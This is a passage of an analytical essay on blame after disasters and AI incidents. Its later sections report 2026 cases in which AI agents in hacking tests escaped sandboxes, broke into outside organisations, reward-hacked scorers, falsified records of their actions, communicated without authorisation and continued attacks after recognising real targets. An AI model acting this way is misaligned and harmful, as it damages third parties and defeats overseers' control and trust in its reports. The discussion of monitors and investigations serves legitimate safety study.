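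Boeing had the usual reasons to begin its account with the pilots. If the aircraft's tail moved when it should not, the standard procedure was to cut the electric power to it with two switches. In April 2019 the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said that the crews had in some cases not completely followed the company's procedures. Sam Graves, the senior Republican on the House Transportation Committee, suggested that pilots trained in the United States would have coped. There was some evidence for focusing on the pilots. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely after a third pilot riding in the cockpit helped them work out what to do.

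Indonesian investigators also found faults in Lion Air's maintenance and in the repair of the sensor, so the airline bore considerable responsibility.

But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew had no way of knowing it existed. This omission is central to the dispute between Boeing and the pilots, because a company can hardly blame pilots for mishandling a system it never told them about. After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots of the procedure, so Boeing's argument should have been stronger for the second. Yet the Ethiopian crew did flip the switches to cut the power. They could not turn the tail back by hand at that speed, and they restored the power.

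The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated the Boeing 737 MAX crashes for 18 months and rejected the idea of a single culprit. Its Democratic majority staff wrote the report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) summarises the main factors, which include production pressure, faulty assumptions about design and performance, a "culture of concealment" at Boeing, and conflicted representation. The last of these arose because the FAA lets some of a manufacturer's own employees check designs on its behalf, which the committee found had put those employees in an impossible position.

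One assumption was that pilots would recognise the fault and correct it within about four seconds. Boeing knew years before the aircraft entered service that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator, with a result he considered catastrophic. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX might have about fifteen more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

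These facts made it very hard for either of them to say that the second crash was unforeseeable. The committee said that the two crashes were "not the result of a singular failure, technical mistake, or mismanaged event", as the Lincoln Daily News reported in *Boeing, FAA failures to blame for 737 MAX crashes*. The next sentence of the report blamed Boeing's engineers, its management and the FAA by name, though the quoted line sounds like a description of a system failure. Levin (2020), in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*, wrote that the findings included deception by the company. Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

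Some disagreement remained after the report and the court cases. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to settle a federal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA, and prosecutors blamed the deception mainly on two of its technical pilots. They tried one of the two, and a jury acquitted him in 2022, much as an earlier jury had cleared Captain Hazelwood of drunkenness. When Ethiopia published its final report at the end of 2022, the NTSB objected that it included too little about the crew's performance.

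Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, without waiting for any of this. Manufacturers now have to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems such as MCAS, and can face penalties if they conceal them. The FAA has to approve the individual manufacturer employees who act on its behalf, and manufacturers may not put undue pressure on them. Certification also has to use more realistic assumptions about how pilots respond in an emergency.

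The act very closely fits the account that blames design and disclosure, but only partly fits the one that blames delegation. Congress kept delegation, probably because the FAA would need far more engineers to do the work itself. Condemning the practice was also a little awkward for Congress, because a law signed on October 5, 2018, 24 days before the Lion Air crash, had encouraged the FAA to delegate more. In its report, the committee could blame Boeing and the FAA more comfortably than its own members.

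Graves, who had stressed the pilots' training, co-sponsored the House bill. The two parties disagreed about the committee's account of the cause but agreed on a law, which is unexpected under the theory that remedies follow from causes. The bill also dealt with pilot training, so each side could find something in it, and people could support better disclosure without saying that the crews were blameless. Boeing needed the public to trust the MAX again, and stricter certification would help with that.

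Congress weakened the remedy once it became expensive. After December 2022, the act would have prevented the FAA from certifying new aircraft without a modern system for alerting crews to faults. Two versions of the MAX were still waiting for certification, and Congress lifted the deadline for them on condition that Boeing made other safety changes. By then, nearly four years had passed since the second crash, and most people had long since stopped following the story.

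### Limits of three chosen cases

Like the crises that Boin and colleagues compared, these cases cannot show how often a particular account of the cause leads to a particular remedy. All three are famous disasters that reached the US Congress, and two led to a well-known law. A fair test would start from a list of every large oil spill or airliner crash, including the many that changed nothing.

These three cases also don't show why Congress acted on ships and aircraft but not on guns. The causes were different, but the cases also differed in other ways. Exxon and Boeing were each one company in an industry the federal government already regulated. A gun law would have affected millions of owners, many of whom vote on the issue, and the parties were already divided over it. Any of these differences could explain the result even if the accounts of cause had no effect, and three cases are too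 few to tell which mattered.

Studies of many shootings give a somewhat better picture than Columbine alone, which would suggest that shootings lead to little legislation. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019), in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, found that a single mass shooting raised the number of firearm bills introduced in a state by 15% over the following year, and by more when media coverage was heavier. Poliquin, in *After mass shootings like Uvalde, national gun control fails*, adds that states often respond by loosening their gun laws. Legislators who think the victims died because nobody nearby was armed can treat the shooting as a reason for more guns. It is more accurate to conclude that the response depends heavily on who controls the legislature.

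It is also hard to decide which account won. The Oil Pollution Act had provisions that fit almost every account of the spill, so whichever one we call the winner will seem to match the remedy. It is better to identify the winner from polls, inquiries or court verdicts before looking at the law. After Columbine, guns were the leading account in the polls, but the main remedy was school security. For the *Exxon Valdez*, the winner depends on whether we ask the public, the jury or the NTSB.

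## Whom do people blame when an AI system causes harm?

Jurors, investigators and television viewers had months or years to decide whom to blame for the *Exxon Valdez* spill. Nobody has yet had to assign blame for an AI disaster on that scale, so researchers rely on other evidence. Some have asked people to read short descriptions of harm done by an AI system and say who was at fault. Others have studied the aftermath of real incidents, most of them fairly small.

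### One bank hack, several culprits

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five experiments about the same fictional bank hack, with participants recruited online in Britain and the United States. In four of the experiments, participants read that investigators had confirmed that a widely used AI system had hacked hundreds of accounts, causing millions of dollars in losses, after an exchange with a user called Henry Brown. In the third experiment, Brown hacked the accounts himself after an exchange with the AI. Participants then rated each party from 0 to 100 on several questions, including how much it had caused the harm and how much blame it deserved.

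In the first experiment, 50 people read that Brown had only asked the AI to "generate money quickly" and that the AI had chosen to hack the accounts. They rated the AI's blame at 78 and Brown's at 45.

In the second experiment, about 160 participants each read one of three versions. In one, Brown ordered the AI to break into the accounts. This is *misuse*, harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. In another, he named only the goal and the AI chose the crime. This is *misalignment*, because the AI used means that its developer did not intend. In the last, Brown only mentioned that he needed money for a political campaign, and the AI decided to get rich to increase its own influence. For the fourth experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a careless developer to the misuse and misalignment versions and analysed the answers of another 159 people.

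| Version | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI | Blame for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, no developer mentioned | 87 | 47 | – |
| Misalignment, no developer mentioned | 50 | 74 | – |
| AI chose the goal as well as the means | 49 | 73 | – |
| Misuse, developer ignored its own test results | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| Misalignment, developer did too little testing | 36 | 68 | 82 |

Blame depended heavily on who had decided to commit the crime. When Brown ordered the hack, people blamed him far more than the AI that carried it out. When the AI chose the crime, they blamed it more than Brown. In the terms of Stone's table, they treated the AI somewhat like a mechanical cause when it followed orders, and more like a person when it made the decision itself.

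People blamed an AI that took a criminal shortcut about as much when it wanted influence as when it was trying to do what Brown had asked. Each group had only about 50 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten points.

People judged a human more harshly than an AI for the same decision. In their third experiment, with 160 participants, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI asked Brown to generate money and Brown decided to hack the bank. Participants gave Brown a blame score of 94, compared with 74 for the AI when it had made the same choice. They gave the AI only 26 for making the vague request, compared with 50 for Brown when he had made it. Carro and Lagnado think people see an AI as having less control over its actions. Earlier findings are mixed. Some studies of self-driving vehicles found that people blamed the system more than the human, while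 a study set on a farm found that they blamed a robot less than a person or a company that made the same decision.

### When the developer is part of the story

In the misuse version of the fourth experiment, the developer's own tests had shown that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks, but the developer released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the misalignment version, the developer had not tested enough to find out. Participants thought the developer with the test results was better able to foresee the harm (81 versus 62), but they blamed the two developers about equally.

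If this holds up, a developer would gain little public sympathy by failing to look for risks. That would be a healthier incentive than the one facing senior officials, who do better if warnings never reach them. But the scenarios differed in more than what the developer knew. The user was a criminal in the scenario where the developer knew about the risk, and at worst careless in the one where the developer had not tested. Researchers would have to keep the user the same to isolate the effect of knowledge.

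In the misalignment version, participants also read that Brown had gone grocery shopping while the AI worked, and that the developer expected users to supervise it closely, which is a defence real companies use. They gave Brown a blame score of only 36, compared with 50 when the story didn't mention a developer. The AI's score hardly changed. In Carro and Lagnado's figures, the developer's score is 14 points higher than the AI's, although one sentence in their discussion seems to describe the AI as the most blamed.

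In the last experiment, 160 people read about an AI with two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When the AI had chosen the crime, Brown's blame fell to 28, while the model got 70 and the tool 79. Adding another culprit seems to reduce the blame on the user, even if the new culprit is only software.

Nobody in these experiments read about a developer that had tested its system properly, so we can't tell how much of the developer's blame was for carelessness and how much was for building the AI at all. The scores also did not have to add up to 100, so people could blame one party without excusing another. In the misuse version with a developer, the three averages add up to about 215. A court that has to divide damages among the parties has less freedom to do this.

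### Mock jurors with 100 points to share

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in civil cases. Each juror read two of four scenarios. In one, a scammer cloned a voice from TikTok videos to fake a kidnapping. In another, a man with kidney problems followed a weight-loss plan that his friend had got from an AI system. In the third, an editor gave an author's unpublished manuscript to an AI system, which leaked it. In the fourth, an AI system deleted business data after the victim had ignored advice to make backups.

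The jurors first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. Among the 190 who passed a comprehension check in both scenarios, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault at least once. It received a share in only a quarter of all the answers, much less often than the bank experiments would suggest. But the tasks were quite different, because these jurors had just learned the legal tests of fault, and the AI had made blunders or helped other people do harm instead of choosing to rob a bank. Jurors who thought AI systems were better able to plan or feel gave the AI hardly more of the fault, with correlations of about 0.1 that might well be zero.

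American courts do not treat an AI system as a person who can owe damages. Nguyen and colleagues explained this to the jurors and asked them to divide the fault again without the AI. In the manuscript case, three jurors had first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One of them moved the AI's whole share to the deployer. Another raised all three remaining shares in proportion, to 12% for the victim, 47% for the deployer and 41% for the user. The third raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, but cut the deployer's from 40% to 30%.

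Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when fault moves from the AI to the victim or the user. If we assume that a company should answer for its AI as an employer does for an employee, blame leaked in 73% of the 97 answers that had faulted the AI. If we instead compare the answers with a proportional division like the second juror's, the figure is 27%, or 26 answers out of nearly 400 overall. The lower figure probably better reflects what jurors meant to do, because anyone who crosses out the AI and keeps the other shares in proportion will move some fault to the victim and the user. Such a shift could still be expensive for a victim, who would receive less compensation or have to collect more of it from a user with no money.

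The scenarios treated the developer and the deployer as one company, on the grounds that two companies would divide responsibility by contract. After a catastrophe, the travel agency and the laboratory that built its model would probably argue in public as well as in court over who was to blame, and the experiment did not test which of them people would believe.

### Liability rules with a cliff

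Under some American liability rules, the amount a party recovers or owes changes sharply when its share of the fault crosses a threshold. In a state that bars victims who bear half the fault or more, a victim who lost $100,000 can recover $51,000 with 49% of the fault but nothing with 50%. Under other rules, a company with 50% of the fault may owe only its own share, but at 51% it may have to pay the user's share too if the user can't. Jurors who know the thresholds could adjust their findings to get the result they want.

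In the last stage, Nguyen and colleagues taught some jurors a rule with a threshold and others only gradual rules. All the jurors saw a calculator that turned their percentages into dollars. None of the four threshold rules had a clear effect by itself. Taken together, they raised the chance of a result on the victim's side of the threshold by 3.9 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 0.3 to 7.6. Only 10 of 258 answers under a threshold rule changed sides, compared with 3 of 131 under the gradual rules.

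One juror cut the victim's fault in the data-loss case from 50% to 49% and gave the same reasons as before. Another raised the deployer's share in the manuscript case from 10% to 51%, assuming the company had assured the user that data would be safe, which the scenario never stated. Nguyen and colleagues report that jurors who crossed a threshold did not mention the rule or the money when they explained their answers.

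Real juries may adjust their findings more often than mock jurors do. Nguyen and colleagues cite research by Eli Best and John Donohue, who found that juries were less likely to assign the victim more than half the fault in states where doing so would bar compensation. The states may differ in other ways, but those jurors were deciding about actual people. Many of the mock jurors also started too far from a threshold for a small adjustment to matter, which would hide some of the effect.

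Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators could safely make careless deployers and users jointly liable, so that a victim could collect the full compensation from either. This would help when jurors shift the AI's fault to a user who can't pay, but not when they shift it to the victim, as they did in about a quarter of the answers that had faulted the AI.

### What companies do after real incidents

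Developers scored highly for blame in the bank experiments, but companies do not necessarily accept that blame. The AI Incident Database collects news reports of harm involving AI systems. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined all 962 incidents in it and looked closely at the 48 for which editors had recorded a public response. Of the 163 reports marked as responses to those 48 incidents, only five were official statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered.

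Companies more often replied to a journalist's question, and in many of these replies they blamed a user or another company. When critics accused *Sports Illustrated* of publishing articles by fake, AI-generated authors, its publisher said a contractor had supplied the articles and had assured it that humans wrote them. After a hospital found that a program for predicting sepsis made many more errors than advertised, the developer pointed out its customers could adjust the program. The bank experiment suggests that blaming the user may not persuade many people, at least when they also know what the developer did wrong.

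Richards and colleagues found that having a known culprit did not make a response more likely. A single organisation had both built and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a response. Nobody could identify the developer or the deployer in 9% of all incidents, but in 29% of those with a response. Most of these involved deepfakes, and the responses came from victims, parents and legislators.

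In 2023, parents at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, learned that students had been sharing AI-made nude images of their classmates. The police never recovered the images, but state politicians promised a law and two members of Congress reintroduced a bill to make sharing such images a crime. Legislators focused on the people who make and share deepfakes and paid little attention to the social media companies that let them stay anonymous. Presumably they found it easiest to agree on punishing deliberate harm.

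These figures are quite uncertain because the database relies mainly on English-language news, and a few prolific editors submitted much of it. A company may have published a statement that nobody added to the database. The 33% is only 16 of 48 incidents, and a difference that small could easily result from which stories the editors chose to follow.

### A rule that attributes incidents to developers

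Researchers have also tried to replace lay judgement with a stated rule. De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, used the same database. They surveyed 202 workers and 197 developers about how an AI system should behave in 171 work tasks, using twelve pairs of opposite traits such as practical or imaginative and fast or explainable. They had a language model read news reports of workplace incidents and identify the traits each AI system had shown. They counted an incident as misaligned if the AI showed a trait workers did not want and the harm would not have happened without it.

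De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues attribute such a case to developers if the developers they surveyed preferred the trait that workers did not want. Suppose an AI tool invents court decisions and a lawyer cites them. If lawyers wanted a practical tool and developers wanted an imaginative one, the developers are at fault under this rule. If both groups wanted a practical tool, the case goes under "other causes". The researchers attributed 74% of the misaligned tasks to developers, although their counts (293 of 378) come to 78%.

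The surveyed developers had not built the systems in the incidents, so the rule shows only that developers in general tend to want something other than what workers want. It also leaves out most of what ordinary people consider when they blame someone, such as whether the company could have foreseen the harm, whether it tested the product, or whether the lawyer should have checked the citations. In the bank experiment, neither the developer nor the users would have wanted an AI that robs people, so the rule would presumably have put the hack under "other causes". But participants rated the developer's blame at 82 out of 100.

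Part of the confusion comes from the word "misaligned". In the safety literature, an AI system is misaligned when it does something its developer did not intend. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues use the word for a mismatch with workers' wishes, and hold developers responsible when the system behaved as they would have liked. Quoting the 74% as the share of accidents caused by AI escaping its developers' control would therefore nearly reverse its meaning.

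### News stories, parties and job titles

Long before these experiments, the political scientist Shanto Iyengar studied how the form of a news story affects blame. In *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), he distinguished episodic news, which shows a particular event or person, from thematic news, which covers general conditions. An episodic report on poverty might follow one family that can't pay its heating bill, while a thematic one might explain changes in wages and benefits. He showed people news programmes that differed in one report, then asked them who was responsible for the problem. Viewers of episodic reports tended to blame individuals, while viewers of thematic reports more often blamed society or the government. The effect was strong for poverty but weak for unemployment, which people blamed on the economy and the government whichever report they saw.

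All the bank scenarios are episodic, since they describe one hack and one user. On Iyengar's account, people should have been more likely to blame Brown or the AI, but in the misalignment version they blamed the developer most. An episodic story can evidently lead people to blame a company if it includes what the company did. Thematic news might still help move people from blaming one laboratory to blaming the way the industry releases its products.

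Malhotra and Kuo studied party loyalty after Hurricane Katrina by surveying a nationally representative sample of 397 American adults in May 2006, according to START, a research consortium that hosts the data. They varied whether the questions mentioned officials' parties and job titles. People who saw the parties tended to blame officials from the other one, while people who learned what the officials were responsible for made more principled judgements. *Partisan Polarization and Blame Attribution in a Federal System* (Malhotra, 2008) found that Republicans and Democrats who saw the job titles changed their views in the same direction.

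Job titles help people judge which officials were supposed to prevent the harm, roughly as the test results helped them judge the bank developer. After an AI catastrophe, people might at first rely more on this kind of information than on party loyalty if neither party had a settled position on who should answer for the software. That could easily change once a president defended the company or a well-known senator attacked it. People might then base their blame as much on the company's political allies as on its safety tests.

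### Does talking about AI as a person protect companies?

The FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that studies how people think about public issues, claims that the wording of the story also affects the remedy. Writing in The Contrarian, a member of the institute criticises politicians for talking as if the AI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face in 2026 had feelings and motives. The member argues that such language leads to "behavior-based, small-ball solutions", like keeping the agents out or punishing them, when the government should regulate the companies that build them. Others object to the word "rogue" for similar reasons.

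The article mentions research on American opinion since 2022 but gives no sample sizes, experiments or figures. The experiments described above offer limited support. People blamed Brown much less when the AI chose the crime, so a story about a machine with a will of its own can reduce how much people blame a person. Carro and Lagnado also cite a 2024 study by Minjoo Joo, which found that people who see a mind in an AI blame it more and hold the human less accountable.

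However, the humans in those cases were users, and the institute is concerned about companies. In the bank scenario, the AI "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously". The institute warns against this kind of language, but people still blamed the developer most. The near-zero correlations among mock jurors don't support the claim either. None of these researchers asked what the government should do. People might well blame an AI and still want strict rules for its maker, just as the owner of a dangerous dog has to keep it on a lead.

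Researchers could test the claim directly without much difficulty. They could give two groups the same facts about a break-in and the company involved, but describe agents that "wanted" the data to one group and software that carried out a search to the other. They could then ask both groups about licences, fines and safety standards. Keeping the facts the same would help show whether the wording caused any difference in the answers. Until someone publishes such a test, the institute's claim is a reasonable hypothesis.

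### From a short story to a catastrophe

In the bank scenarios, investigators have already confirmed what happened. After a real catastrophe, companies, officials and victims would dispute almost every part of that account. Maestas, Atkeson and colleagues (2008), in *Shifting the Blame*, describe how national, state and local officials each tried to blame the other levels of government after Katrina. The only rival account given to participants in the AI experiments was the developer's remark that users should supervise the system.

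They were probably much calmer too, since they had lost nothing themselves and the fictional victims had lost only money. Atkeson and Maestas, in *Catastrophic Politics*, call the aftermath of Katrina "emotion-laden" and treat public opinion after such events as dependent on outside information. A person who has watched a week of funerals might blame everyone more or might focus on a single culprit, and we can't tell which from responses to a fictional bank hack.

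The scores are therefore poor predictions. I trust the large contrasts more, particularly the difference between an AI that follows a criminal order and one that chooses the crime, which appeared in three experiments. The findings on blame for developers may apply less well to real cases, because participants learned at once that the company had ignored or skipped its tests. In a real case the company would hold those records, and the public might not see them until long after it had decided whom to blame.

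## How were the AI agent break-ins of 2026 explained, and by whom?

After the AI break-ins of 2026, the developers held most of the records. OpenAI and Anthropic published long accounts of what had gone wrong, and both changed their explanations within weeks.

### Break-ins during tests

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software by launching tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym. Each agent was meant to work alone and without internet access, but hundreds got out and, from July 11 to 13, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran commands on its servers and took credentials and a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on July 20 and said so publicly the next day.

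Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then searched its records and found that Claude had entered the systems of three outside organisations during similar tests. It later found a fourth incident. Models from Meta and Google also entered outside companies' systems during tests, and an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare site.

In the Hugging Face and Claude cases, the developers had switched off the safeguards that stop customers from using the models for hacking, because they wanted to know what the models could do without them. Each developer ran the model and set the task, so it was also the deployer and user and could not blame a careless customer. Anthropic could point to one other party, a firm called Irregular that had built the tests.

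### OpenAI's two accounts

In its first post, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said the models were "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym and had gone to extreme lengths for a narrow goal. It called the event unprecedented and stressed that the test environment was highly isolated. The agents had escaped through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. OpenAI's main lesson was that safety had to keep pace with rapidly advancing capabilities. It said it had left the safeguards off on purpose, but it did not present this, or anything else anyone had done, as a serious mistake.

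Hugging Face, the victim, did not accuse OpenAI either. In a statement in the same post, its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI and said the incident showed that AI safety would not be solved by "any single company working in secret". He proposed broad, open access to AI for defenders. Hugging Face's business is sharing models openly, so his proposal is a good example of Kingdon's solutions waiting for a problem.

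OpenAI's second account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), came five weeks later and called the break-in a "warning shot" for the company and the world. It presented the break-in as evidence that capable agents without proper safeguards can now get around technical controls, cooperate through unapproved channels and take dangerous actions that no human directed.

This time OpenAI listed four kinds of misaligned behaviour that had contributed. The first was reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. The others were persisting at tasks that seemed impossible, communicating with other agents without authorisation, and adopting one another's goals. OpenAI had traced two of these patterns to training. Complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and the training had then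 reinforced it. Severe cases of unauthorised communication had also become more common during such a run.

The tests made things worse because many agents were looking for a way to pass a test they could not pass honestly. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the break-in.

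The most damaging part of the account for OpenAI was that it had not run its existing chain-of-thought monitors on these tests. These systems read the reasoning a model writes as it works and flag signs of trouble. OpenAI estimated that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. In a later experiment, the model was over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it ran with the instructions and controls used in the public version of ChatGPT.

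OpenAI also had early warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. The leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not realise what this meant, and the tests resumed after repairs. Axios reported this under the headline *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Boin and colleagues found the same pattern in the crises they studied, with investigators discovering early warnings that never reached the right people. OpenAI blamed the procedures it used to pass on such warnings and named nobody. It also said that some signals should have prompted an earlier response "with the benefit of hindsight", which leaves open whether they should have done so at the time.

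### Anthropic changes its account

On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gave a much milder explanation. The prompts had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, Claude did have access, and it mistook the real systems it found for parts of the exercise. Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model).

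Anthropic also said its case differed from OpenAI's because its models had used a path that was already open, whereas OpenAI's had broken through a closed one. It had found the incidents itself, in a review of 141,006 test runs, and the two victims it had been in touch with by then had not noticed anything. It acknowledged that it and Irregular could both have checked the connections and monitored the tests more carefully, and said it would fix things "as if the responsibility were ours alone". The "as if" suggests that Anthropic thought the responsibility was shared.

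Some facts in the same post were hard to reconcile with this explanation. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as a fictional target. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the company's systems were real, and it carried on. Claude Mythos 5 noted that publishing a piece of malicious software would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then concluded that it was in a simulation after all and published the software, which ran on 15 real systems.

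By August 31 Anthropic had moved to a mixed explanation. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. On September 9 Anthropic went further and withdrew its earlier judgement. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) called the two problems "biased reasoning", a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and "recklessness", a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

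Anthropic had changed its mind largely because of an experiment. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident, after editing the evidence so that the environment looked more obviously real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a second check, the researchers showed separate copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had said.

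The models also differed. The internal research model stopped its attack once it worked out that its target was real, but it carried on in most later reruns, so it may have stopped by luck. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack.

"Recklessness" is a word for people, and in law it usually means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Anthropic in effect treated its model as a court treats a defendant who says he didn't know. It tested what the model would have done if it had known, and found that it would have done much the same thing. This is stronger evidence than the model's own explanation, though Anthropic was testing its own product and had only a few incidents to study. Anthropic did not find a single cause in the training.

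Anthropic still thinks the break-ins would not have happened if Irregular's test environments had been properly sealed. The misconfiguration and the misalignment were each necessary, so both accounts are true, but they differ on who is responsible. An open connection is partly the tester's mistake and can be closed in an afternoon, while the model's behaviour is the responsibility of the developer, which sells the model.

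U.S. Rep. Casar's office also criticized Anthropic's account, writing to the company that the earliest incident then known, in April, had gone undetected for about three months and that Anthropic had started looking only two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The office argued that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The fourth incident strengthens this criticism, because it happened in January and Anthropic found it in August.

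### Tests that were not misconfigured

Meta and Google also pointed to misconfigured test environments, and Meta named its outside tester, Irregular. Misconfiguration can explain a break-in only if the environment was supposed to be closed, so two other cases from 2026 help in judging that explanation.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. These actions cannot be blamed on a mistaken connection, which makes the alignment explanation considerably more convincing for the other incidents as well.

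In simulated versions of Anthropic's own incident, its newer models took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks improved training may explain the difference, but is cautious about how far the result generalises. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether the newer models are better trained or have become better at noticing that they are being tested. If they have become better at noticing tests, the improvement might not carry over to the real internet.

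The other case involved Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Trajectory Labs, a research company, told agents to find the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and repeatedly told them never to stop or give up. On October 20, about 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, the research group that owns the set of problems, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), a Russian summary of material published by the two organisations. The agents looked for administrators' credentials, and some claimed to be staff. Epoch could not independently confirm which model they were using.

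Trajectory Labs had not told the agents to hack anything, but it gave them an impossible task and forbade them to stop, so much of the responsibility falls on the people who set the task. If the same thing had happened with a paying customer's agents, Google could have blamed the user with some justification. Impossible tasks were also important in OpenAI's case, and Anthropic now asks its outside testers to confirm beforehand that a challenge can be solved. "We gave it a task it could not complete" is much less dramatic than the other explanations, but it may be the most useful one for anyone who runs these systems.

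### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such systems under control. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

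Their findings supported OpenAI's account in several ways. Nearly all the agents had started with an ordinary ExploitGym task, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Their instructions had limited them to one method. Between 30% and 40% of the targets were impossible to break by the intended method, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat. In a shorter summary of the same work, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, as opposed to the automatic scorer.

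Wijk and colleagues also weakened OpenAI's July explanation that the models wanted to obtain the test's solutions. They concluded that the attack was mainly meant to find out how the scorer worked, so that agents could make a dishonest answer look honest. At least 20% of the agents they studied expressed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% had records with some falsified results, though all the examples found were small tests. Agents that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others were not "hyperfocused" on a narrow goal. Many also joined the attack after recognising that it was out of scope and unethical.

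According to OpenAI's August account, the cheating was pointless. The agents believed the scorer would check how they had found each answer, but OpenAI's version did not, and many agents had already had the correct answer for days.

The terms of the investigation determined which account it could test. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. They agreed on seven questions with the company, including one that OpenAI had asked for, on whether ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards were effective and how well OpenAI had investigated. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and it removed some context about how the main model had been trained and used. It also suggested other changes, and in response the investigators edited some of the structure, emphasis and tone.

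As a result, the outside report gives a strong account of what the agents did but contains very little about whether OpenAI was careless. Almost all the public evidence of carelessness came from OpenAI. Resodihardjo saw this risk in an inquiry's terms of reference.

Another weakness is that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read around 1,300 long transcripts, and that model accounted for about 5% of the attacking agents. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

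A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* praised the investigators but accused OpenAI of imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent inquiry. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the NTSB, which investigated the *Exxon Valdez*. METR itself wants a fuller inquiry, which could take weeks or months. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the questions it would cover, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned remedies would deal with it.

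METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It runs for at least eight weeks, covers records from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. METR kept that inquiry separate from its November 5 study of Anthropic, which was about the use of AI in the company's own research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

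### The dispute over "rogue"

ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reported that Anthropic and Meta had said their own AI systems "had also gone rogue". In July, Anthropic had said nearly the opposite, blaming the setup and giving its model the benefit of the doubt. "Rogue" had become the standard description of the break-ins, regardless of what the companies wrote.

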